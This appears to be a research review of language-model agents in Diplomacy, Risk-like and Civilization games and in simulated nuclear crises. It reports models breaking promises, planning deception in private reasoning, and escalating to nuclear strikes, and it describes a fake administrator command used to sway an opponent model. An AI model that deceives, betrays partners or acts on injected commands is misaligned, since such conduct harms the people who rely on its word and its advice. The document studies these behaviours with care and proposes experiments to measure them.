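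Meta's program Cicero, trained on records of human games, reached human level at Diplomacy in 2022 by combining a language model with a separate planning system. Its developers had said it would never intentionally backstab its allies, but *AI Deception* (2023), a survey that examined transcripts of its games, found that it did. In one game, playing as France, Cicero made a commitment it never intended to keep and attacked allies once they stopped being useful. It finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

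*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) concluded that Cicero won at Diplomacy mostly through better strategy and less through communication. Deception may therefore not have been the main reason for its success, and a program can win the game without being especially good at alliances.

Two years later, Guan, Kong and colleagues (2024) built *Richelieu*, a Diplomacy agent that needed no records of human games. Before each negotiation, the agent identifies its friends and enemies and sets short-term goals. It also keeps a credibility score for every other player, which it updates by comparing what the player said with what the player then did. Deception was part of the design, since the harness also prompts the model to judge whether the other player is lying and whether it needs to deceive that player.

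In games where Richelieu controlled three or four powers and Cicero the rest, each Richelieu power won 6.7 to 6.8 percent of the time and each Cicero power 6.0 to 6.1 percent. With about 1,000 games per set-up, this gap could be chance. Adding the negotiation step to a simpler version of Richelieu raised its win rate only from 3.3 to 3.8 percent but cut its defeat rate from 65 to 57 percent, so if the comparison is sound, negotiation helped it avoid defeat more than it helped it win.

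### A harness for ordinary models

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, tested general-purpose models without any training for the game. Their harness turns the board into text. For each of the player's units, it lists the neighbouring territories, the nearest foreign units and the nearest supply centers the player doesn't own, with the paths to them. For an Italian army in Venice, for instance, it notes that an Austrian fleet is in neighbouring Trieste. The model also sees its legal moves, its goals, its private diary and its ratings of the other powers, on a five-step scale from enemy to ally. If the model fails to give a unit a usable order after a retry, the unit holds.

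In the main benchmark, the tested model always played France, and six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model, played the other powers. Each model played 20 games, which ended by the close of the game year 1925 at the latest, with three rounds of negotiation before each set of moves. The paper gives the number of models as 13 in one place and 16 in another. Duffy and colleagues list scores for 12 in a longer version from August 2025.

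game score = years survived + supply centers + years left if the player wins

A model that survives to 1925 with 16 centers scores 25 + 16, or 41, counting years from 1900. One that wins in 1920 with 18 centers scores 25 + 18 + 5, or 48. OpenAI's o3 came first with an average of 41.2, followed by Kimi-K2 with 40.6, while Mistral-Small scored 31.1. Between 6 and 14 percent of each model's orders were invalid.

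Other powers stayed on good terms with o3 even when it had a large army, but not with Kimi-K2. Duffy and colleagues wondered whether o3's friendships held it back by making it reluctant to take land from allies. When they repeated the games without negotiation, o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew from 0.65 points (p = 0.79) to 3.1 (p = 0.021). This is weak evidence for their idea, because the p-values imply standard errors of about 2.4 and 1.3 points, and chance could easily explain the difference between the two leads.

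The models' ratings of each other also changed during the game, starting out mostly neutral and then splitting towards friendship and hostility. Every model except Claude Opus 4 rated the other powers more and more as enemies as it gained supply centers, though their ratings of it stayed closer to neutral. This growing hostility is what one would expect if allies become obstacles as victory approaches, but a large power also borders more rivals, so the ratings may partly reflect the wars it was already fighting.

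### Counting broken promises

To measure reliability, Duffy and colleagues tracked France's promises in eight games for each of four models. One instance of GPT-4o read France's messages and sorted any promises into four kinds: defence (such as a non-aggression pact), neutrality, joint attacks, and support for another power's units. If it found several promises, it kept only the one it was most confident about. A second instance then compared that promise with France's next orders and counted it as broken if France violated it directly or indirectly, or failed to act.

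The average share of broken promises ranged from 35.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2 percent for Kimi-K2. In the table, the first figure is the share of promises broken, and the figure in brackets is the share of the model's promises that were of that kind.

| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% (14.7%) | 10.4% (41.8%) | 59.8% (25.2%) | 65.8% (18.3%) |
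| Qwen3 | 34.1% (7.9%) | 25.3% (48.8%) | 62.3% (25.6%) | 74.4% (17.7%) |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% (27.8%) | 23.2% (31.9%) | 78.1% (5.4%) | 76.0% (35.0%) |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% (13.3%) | 29.9% (30.4%) | 61.6% (47.9%) | 71.8% (8.4%) |

Kimi-K2 looks worse partly because it made so many promises of joint attacks, which all four models usually broke. If Gemini had made the same mix of promises as Kimi-K2, and had broken each kind at the rate Gemini actually did, it would have broken about 40 percent of them, which would remove roughly a third of the gap between the two models.

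Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand the strategic drawbacks of promises, since they kept promises that demanded little and broke those that limited their freedom. Lack of skill could also explain much of this pattern. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, and many of the weaker models ordered their units to hold more than half the time. Supporting an ally requires a correctly written order for the right unit, and in the longer version of the paper, Duffy and colleagues say that models rarely used support orders and often got them wrong. They score a botched attempt to help as a betrayal.

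A model could also break a promise because it forgot making it. When it writes its orders, it sees only its own summary of the negotiations, so it can easily break a promise by accident if the summary leaves it out.

The judges are another weak point. In a check on 50 messages, three versions of the judge agreed 84 percent of the time, which is moderate agreement after correcting for chance. All three were GPT-4o with different randomness settings, so the check measured only GPT-4o's consistency with itself, and people might disagree with its judgments.

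The models broke promises to their immediate neighbours more often than promises to other players. Neighbours are the most useful early allies and the easiest later targets, so the theory would predict more betrayal between them. But most promises that require complicated orders also involve neighbours, so the models may have broken these promises by mistake.

### Lies, apologies and fake commands

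In a separate experiment, Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which every other power considered Turkey an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to improve those relationships in one round of talks. The model had to use an assigned method: reason, a sincere apology, lying, an appeal to empathy, an appeal to fairness, or a fake administrator's command to obey. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1-mini each tried every method 20 times, always against Mistral-Small.

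Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, which had very little effect. Lying succeeded 11 percent of the time overall, while the fake command succeeded 31 percent of the time and changed the ratings more than twice as much. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded only with the command.

Success meant that another power raised its rating of Turkey by at least one step, for example from "enemy" to "unfriendly", but that power might still attack. Mistral-Small was the only target, and the fake command exploited its tendency to follow instructions, which has little to do with alliances. A stronger model might ignore the command and still believe a convincing lie.

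### How much the prompt changes play

Because the models wasted many turns holding still, the same researchers also rewrote the instructions in three steps, each more aggressive than the last. With the final version, Mistral-Small's share of hold orders fell from 58.9 to 24.1 percent. Devstral-Small, playing France, won nine games out of ten instead of three and captured nearly twice as many supply centers. A difference of that size is unlikely to be luck, even with so few games.

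The first new prompt told the model to support its own attacks first and its allies' moves second. Duffy and colleagues didn't report promise-keeping under the different prompts, so it's unclear whether this advice led to more broken promises, as one might expect.

The technology publication Every publicly streamed matches from the project before the academic study appeared. Every's *AI Diplomacy* entered 18 models, and its June 2025 article describes o3 scheming against other models and Claude often choosing peace over victory. DeepSeek-R1 threatened a rival, "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight." These impressions come from a few games and were picked out by someone watching for drama. They suggest differences between models worth measuring, as do Claude Opus 4's unusual ratings in the later study, but they don't establish that Claude is more loyal.

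### Promises under hidden information

In April 2026, O'Neill and colleagues tested newer models in a game that, like Civilization, hides part of the board from players. The game is a simplified version of Risk with 12 territories and four players. Each player sees only the territories it holds or borders, and has a secret objective to conquer two particular regions. Once a turn, a player can open a private negotiation of up to eight messages, but nothing enforces the agreements players make. Players can also send troops to strengthen someone else's territory.

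In one of their examples, an alliance lasted only as long as it was useful. Yellow hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted, and allied with both Blue and Green. It then persuaded Blue to attack Green. When Blue betrayed it mid-game, Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, renewed the alliance and accepted Blue's troops. On turn 17, Yellow attacked Blue and won.

The six models in the study, which included GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept 70.2 percent of their agreements on average. People who played from the same starting positions kept 65.4 percent. This difference was well within chance (p = 0.43), although the paper's abstract calls humans significantly less reliable than the models. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro, which kept 77.7 percent, was significantly more reliable than people.

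O'Neill and colleagues also read the models' private reasoning for signs of an intent to deceive. They found such signs in 20.2 percent of negotiations on average and in 31.2 percent of Gemini's, even though Gemini kept more agreements than the average model. A player can mislead an ally about its objective and still carry out everything it agreed to, so a count of broken promises would miss this kind of deception. It would also wrongly count as deception any promises that a player meant to keep but couldn't.

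The researchers then changed one agent's situation and left the other players as they were, using 162 starting positions.

| Change to the agent | Win rate | Agreements kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 70.6% |
| Can't negotiate | 12.3% (p = 0.013) | (none made) |
| Told to deal with one partner | 16.7% (p = 0.10) | 77.0% |
| Told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% (p = 0.017) | 62.2% |

Negotiation clearly helped. Agents told to deal with a single partner kept more of their agreements, as the theory of repeated dealings predicts, though this may also be because they had fewer conflicting promises. Deception also helped, at least against opponents whose instructions hadn't changed. If all four players had received the same advice, they might have stopped believing each other, and the benefit could have disappeared.

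### Disposition or instructions

A model that breaks a promise in one of these games may be following its instructions. In the longer version of their paper, Duffy and colleagues print the standard instructions, which set the goal of "world domination" and advise the model to expand aggressively. The prompt for writing orders adds that fewer than 18 supply centers is not enough. Duffy and colleagues describe these baseline prompts as minimal, but though short, they favor conquest over alliances.

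The four models broke promises at different rates despite having the same instructions, so the prompt isn't the whole explanation. Some of the difference may come from disposition, meaning how a model tends to behave unless told otherwise. Some may come from skill at writing orders or from what each model put in its summaries. With only eight games per model, luck could also matter.

The longer paper also contrasts two games played by Kimi-K2. As France, it threatened an Italy run by Devstral-Small, got what it demanded and invaded anyway. As Turkey, facing a Russia run by o3, it gave up Constantinople for a ceasefire, then offered Russia information about Italy as it lost the rest of its territory. Duffy and colleagues think Kimi-K2 adjusts to the strength of its opponent. But the two games also differed in country, position and who was making the threats, and any of these could explain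 the difference in its behavior.

Prompts can change how a model talks. When O'Neill and colleagues told agents to deceive when necessary, the share of negotiations with deception rose from 21 to 83 percent. The share of agreements kept fell by only 8 percentage points, so the agents mostly lied in ways that didn't require breaking a deal. Even the agents without this instruction were told that only one player could win and that deals weren't binding, so the 21 percent doesn't measure how much they deceive without encouragement. CivAgent's deception test doesn't measure this either, because one side was told to deceive.

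None of these studies tests models that are instructed both to win and to keep their word. If promise-breaking dropped sharply under that instruction, the models had mostly been treating betrayal as part of the task. If it hardly changed, the cause would more likely be poor execution or a disposition that the instruction couldn't override. Duffy and colleagues' harness could help distinguish these explanations, because after each negotiation it has the model write down which moves it agreed to and whether it intends to make them. Researchers could then separate lies, where the model already planned to break its promise, from cases where it planned to keep the promise but changed its mind or made a mistake when giving orders.

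### From Diplomacy to Civilization

Allies have more to gain from each other in Civilization than in Diplomacy. Once players in Diplomacy have taken the unclaimed supply centers, one power can grow only if another shrinks. In Civilization, two neighbors at peace can both keep growing for a hundred turns, so each turn of peace is worth more and a betrayal has to gain more to be worthwhile. But if one ally grows a little faster every turn, it may become too strong to attack and go on to win peacefully, so the slower ally has a reason to attack early.

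Hidden information makes a reputation harder to build. In Diplomacy, all seven players see every order as soon as the game carries it out, so they can tell who kept their word. In Civilization, if Egypt promises Rome that it will attack Greece on the far side of the map, Rome may never learn whether Egypt's army left home. Agents that seldom check on the wider world, like those in Civilization VI, would be especially easy to deceive. The Risk-like game has some of this uncertainty, but it is much shorter than Civilization and has no research or cities to develop.

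Treaties that the game partly enforces discourage betrayal. In Civilization V, war cancels a research agreement and both partners lose by it, so an attacker gives up more while the agreement runs. In the example of Rome and Egypt, a pending payment worth 5 points would make the attack unprofitable with nine or eight turns left, when it would otherwise be profitable. Freeciv can also let allies share a victory, so an ally doesn't have to become the last rival.

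The rates from Diplomacy therefore shouldn't be read as forecasts for Civilization. A model that broke half its promises as France might break fewer in a game where peace is more rewarding and ending a treaty carries a penalty, or more in a game where no one can see it break them. In any of these games, though, a scorer will probably need to know what a player intended as well as what it did.

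## Declaring war and escalating

A player can start a war by betraying an ally or by attacking a neighbour it has no agreement with. Either way, it has to weigh what it might capture against the soldiers, trade and safety it could lose.

### When a war is worth starting

Suppose Rome wants an Egyptian city that would be worth 60 points of production over the rest of the game. Rome has a 60 percent chance of taking it, so the attack gains 36 points on average. If the attack fails, Rome loses 30 points to Egypt's counterattack, an average loss of 12. The extra soldiers take 15 points of production, and the war cancels a research agreement worth 8. That leaves Rome 1 point better off on average, so the war is barely worth starting. If Persia also has a 20 percent chance of taking a 40-point Roman city while the army is away, the average result falls to −7, and Rome should stay at peace.

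Distance also affects which rival is easier to attack. In the Scythian game that Andrews and colleagues use as an example, the agent's diplomacy report lists army strengths of 245 for Babylon, 198 for France and 156 for Scythia. France has the weaker army of the two rivals, but Paris is 27 tiles from Scythia's horse archers. Even over open ground, the archers would need seven turns to get there, and ordinary warriors would need fourteen. In that time France could train more defenders, while Scythia's own cities would have fewer. Babylon's capital is only 13 tiles from the archers, but its army is stronger. Babylon is also on friendly terms with Scythia, so an attack would probably end Scythia's best chance of an ally.

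Whether a war is worth fighting also depends on its aim. A player pursuing conquest must capture a rival's original capital to win, while a player building a spaceship would gain only another city to defend. A player may also go to war to stop a rival who is about to win. If Rome has a 2 percent chance of winning in peace and a 5 percent chance if it attacks the leader, it should attack, even though it will probably still lose.

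### Mistakes about war in Civilization V

Chen and colleagues give anecdotes of mistakes about war in *Vox Deorum*, such as choosing the "WinningWars" strategy while losing, but do not report how often they occurred. The descriptions of the strategies show why such mistakes could be harmful.

"WinningWars" puts production into strike forces and less into defence. The alternative, "LosingWars", halts expansion, culture, science and trade to concentrate on survival. A model that picks "WinningWars" while its cities are falling therefore weakens their defences to launch more attacks. But this can't have eliminated many civilizations, because those played by both models survived as often as those played by VPAI.

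The list of strategies may also encourage spending on a "phony war" with a distant enemy. The description of "AtWar" recommends it during active warfare with one or more civilizations and notes that it halts cultural, religious and diplomatic projects, but does not mention distance. A model that reads this advice loosely could commit its whole economy to war even when the enemy is too far away for its army ever to arrive.

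Chen and colleagues mention that VPAI could start a war before the model is ready, but they don't report observing one. Such a war would be a coordination failure between the two programs and weak evidence about the model's judgment.

Researchers could use the game records to replace these anecdotes with counts. They could look up which strategy was in force on the turn of each declaration of war. They could also count how often "WinningWars" was in force while a civilization was losing cities, and compare the models with VPAI, whose strategic part uses the same list of strategies.

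### The bombing of Toulouse

In Civilization VI, an agent that gives every order itself can also make its own war decisions. *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* describes a game in which the Claude agent noticed the spread of French culture too late, and all its countermeasures failed. The agent built two nuclear devices and used them on Toulouse, but France won by another route.

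The first failure was late detection, which is a case of the sensorium effect and has nothing to do with aggression. The playbook for CivBench (Civ VI) advises checking every type of victory every 20 turns. If the agent had done this, it would have checked about five times during the hundred turns that French culture was spreading, and would have had time to invest in its own culture.

The choice of weapon is harder to judge. A cultural victory in Civilization VI depends on attracting tourists, and those a civilization has already attracted still count after it loses a city. Bombing Toulouse could therefore slow France but not undo its progress. Suppose France needed 20 more tourists and was gaining 4 a turn, one of them because of Toulouse. Destroying the city would delay the victory from five turns to seven. Two extra turns would help only a player who could win in that time or keep attacking.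 The bombing also did not stop France's other route to victory. It may still have been the best move left. Wilkinson's post says that the tools the agent had built to respond failed, which may have ruled out some peaceful options.

A nuclear strike is a legal move in Civilization VI, and a player trying to win has no reason within the game to spare a rival's city. Many human players would have made the same move. The bombing shows that the agent was willing to use nuclear weapons in a game it was trying to win, but it doesn't show whether the agent would still have used them if told that defeat was acceptable.

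Replays could separate these causes. Researchers could load a save from about turn 200 and show the agent the victory standings. If it defended itself peacefully, that would point to late detection as the cause of the bombing. They could also load a save from just before the strike and tell the agent that it is allowed to lose but must not use nuclear weapons first. If it obeyed, it had probably bombed Toulouse because it thought its task was to win. If it bombed the city anyway, that would be much more worrying than the original game.

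### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Researchers have also built simulations to study escalation. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts and were easily swayed by how the scenario was framed. Both studies are mainly of historical interest because the models they used are now several generations old.

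*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tests GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in one of seven scenarios, such as a test of an alliance, a contest over resources or a threat to a regime's survival. Each turn, both models assess the situation and predict the other's move. Each then announces an intended action and secretly chooses its actual one, which may be different. Both actions take effect at the same time.

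The models choose from 30 options on an escalation ladder, which runs from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to all-out nuclear war. Payne scores these options from −95 to 1000, but the models are given only descriptions. Occasionally an accident replaces a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model is told about the accident.

Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted a total of 329 turns, and each model made 14 appearances. The table's nuclear columns give shares of those appearances, and its wins exclude games between copies.

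| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | Strategic nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

By Payne's count, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. Strategic nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice.

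No model used any of the eight options for making a concession. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting line, which made up 6.9 percent of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear moves.

In one game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 went from restraint to a nuclear campaign in a single turn. On turn 17, it announced nuclear posturing (175 on Payne's scale) and followed through. On turn 18, it announced something stronger (350) but took only conventional military action (80). On turn 19, the last of the game, Gemini expected a conventional offensive, but GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign (725), which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident then turned this into strategic nuclear war.

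Payne writes that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint, but he leaves open whether it did so on purpose. It may simply have run out of time. A player that expects to lose on the last turn, like Rome in the earlier example, risks little by gambling.

### What the nuclear figures leave open

The 95 percent figure for tactical nuclear use may be somewhat too high. Payne counts any choice scored at 450 or above as tactical use, which includes a strategic nuclear threat (850) and a final nuclear warning (950), though neither necessarily involves firing a weapon. In one game, Claude chose a strategic threat and explained that it would keep the conflict "below actual nuclear use". A player that jumped straight to such a threat would still be counted as having used a tactical weapon.

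Accidents may also have raised the figure. At least one occurred in 86 percent of the games, and they always made an action more aggressive. If one side fires a weapon by accident and the other responds deliberately, the accident helped cause the second strike. Running the same games without accidents would show how much difference they make.

GPT-5.2's median peak on the ladder was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. But the alliance and power-transition scenarios had no deadlines, while those about regime survival and the fear of a first strike did. GPT-5.2 may therefore have reacted to the higher stakes as much as to the deadline. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two, though he thinks time pressure is the better explanation because each model behaved consistently across scenarios. Playing each scenario both with and without a deadline would separate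 them. GPT-5.2 also won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight with one, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.06 by Fisher's exact test).

The instructions may also have encouraged aggression. They describe one leader as unpredictable and tell some players that their opportunity may not come again. Claude cited that line and its role as the aggressor as reasons to press its advantage. Gemini called its reputation for unpredictability "a tool, not just a trait". Such statements may reflect a model's disposition or only its skill at playing an assigned role.

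Every game also ended with a winner, either by knockout or by the final balance between the two sides, so a compromise that left both countries better off could not count as a success for both. This may help explain why no player conceded anything. The tournament had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have been more restrained under the same rules.

The rules can't explain everything, however, because models behaved differently in the same scenario. In the alliance crisis, Claude and Gemini reached a strategic nuclear threat in a game of 16 turns. Claude and GPT-5.2 peaked at 575 on the ladder, in 19 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. Each result comes from a single game, but such large gaps suggest that the choice of model matters.

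### Giving one side a goal

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (September 2026), League and Dawson found much less escalation until they changed one side's instructions. In their wargame, a long-standing border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, turns into a military crisis. The AI players set their own aims and describe their moves in their own words.

In the first version, the players avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, but the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only in the third version, which gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms.

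League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives, rather than the model's disposition, may cause escalation. They contrast this with an explanation by Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame the models' training text, arguing that it contains a great deal about coercion and deterrence and comparatively little about how to de-escalate.

The two explanations are compatible. A model may have learned mostly coercive strategies from its training text but use them only when an objective calls for them. League and Dawson accept that they can't decide between the explanations from a few runs of each version. Their game also differs from Payne's in at least two ways, since his players had specified goals and chose from a menu. League and Dawson don't know which of these differences mattered.

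The wording of Red's objective may also matter, because "on its own terms" rules out most compromises. An explicit goal of settling the dispute with as few deaths as possible might have reduced escalation. If Red kept its new weapons in the third version, the experiment also doesn't show how the objective would have affected escalation without them.

A larger experiment could separate the effect of an explicit goal from the effect of a menu of moves. Researchers would run one model through four versions of the same crisis, with or without the goal and with a menu or free-form moves. About 24 games per version would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in nuclear use from 30 to 70 percent. Repeating the experiment with other models would show how much a model's disposition adds. To test Panda and Reddie's explanation, researchers would also have to change the training text, for example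 by training copies of one model on different accounts of past crises.

### Does it predict conduct outside games?

Dropping a nuclear bomb in Civilization VI doesn't show that a person is willing to kill real people. The rules reward conquest, the victims are imaginary, and other players expect ruthless play. A model may likewise treat both Civilization and a crisis simulation as games. If so, its choices are better evidence of how it follows rules than of the advice it would give a government.

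The results are still relevant, because a model would also learn about a real crisis mostly through text. Its instructions might include an objective much like Red's, and it could pursue that objective just as literally. A commentator quoted by Common Dreams about Payne's study raised a related worry, that models may not understand "stakes" as people do. Such a model might know that a crisis was real and still give too little weight to the deaths.

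Some evidence suggests that models behave consistently from one game to another. Payne compares his results with those of an earlier study he did with Baptiste Alloui-Cros. It covered nearly 32,000 decisions in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with or exploit each other. In that study, Google's Gemini was ruthless, OpenAI's models cooperated even when it hurt them, and Claude was flexible. Payne sees similar personalities in the nuclear crises, although the models there were newer.

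This consistency has limits. GPT-5.2 was restrained in the other games but not when it faced a deadline. In Civilization V, GPT-OSS-120B favoured conquest in one set-up and diplomacy in another. A model's behaviour in one game is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave in a different situation, even if that situation is also a game. This applies to evidence of safety as well as danger, since a model that keeps the peace in one scenario may escalate in the next.

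Researchers could test whether a model escalates because it treats the game as play. They would present the same military position as a strategy game, a training exercise for officials, and an apparently live request for advice, then ask the model what to do next, with and without an instruction to win. If the model recommended a nuclear strike only in the game, it was probably treating the game as play. That explanation would be much weaker if its advice stayed the same in all three settings. The model might recognize the live request as a test, so the experiment couldn't fully reproduce a real crisis.

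### Wargames as stress tests

One could conclude from these results that language models should have no part in strategic planning. A small change in the instructions can turn a cautious player into one that uses nuclear weapons, and nobody can yet predict which changes will do so. League and Dawson add that models invent facts, especially over long exchanges, and usually sound confident when they do. An official under pressure might not realize that wording the question differently would have produced quite different advice.

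League and Dawson themselves conclude nearly the opposite about wargames. They expect AI systems to inform national security decisions at every level, so they want those systems in the games that test how such decisions hold up in a crisis. AI players can also repeat a game far more often than people can. Most of the supposedly analytic wargames that League and Dawson reviewed had too few controls and no adequate measure of how much of their results could be due to chance. Payne also wants to use models to explore crises, provided that researchers first establish where the models' reasoning matches people's and where it differs.

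Testing models in wargames is useful even to a government that intends to keep them out of its own strategic planning, because the tests could show what might happen if an ally or a rival let them in. A government that wants models' advice has even more reason to look for failures before relying on it.

A failure in a wargame is useful to know about even if it would happen less often outside the game. If a model escalates whenever one side has a deadline, its users can avoid giving it deadlines, or check its advice more carefully when there is one. A peaceful result is much less useful. League and Dawson's players, for example, avoided war in the first two versions of the crisis, and anyone who had stopped testing there would have thought them safe.
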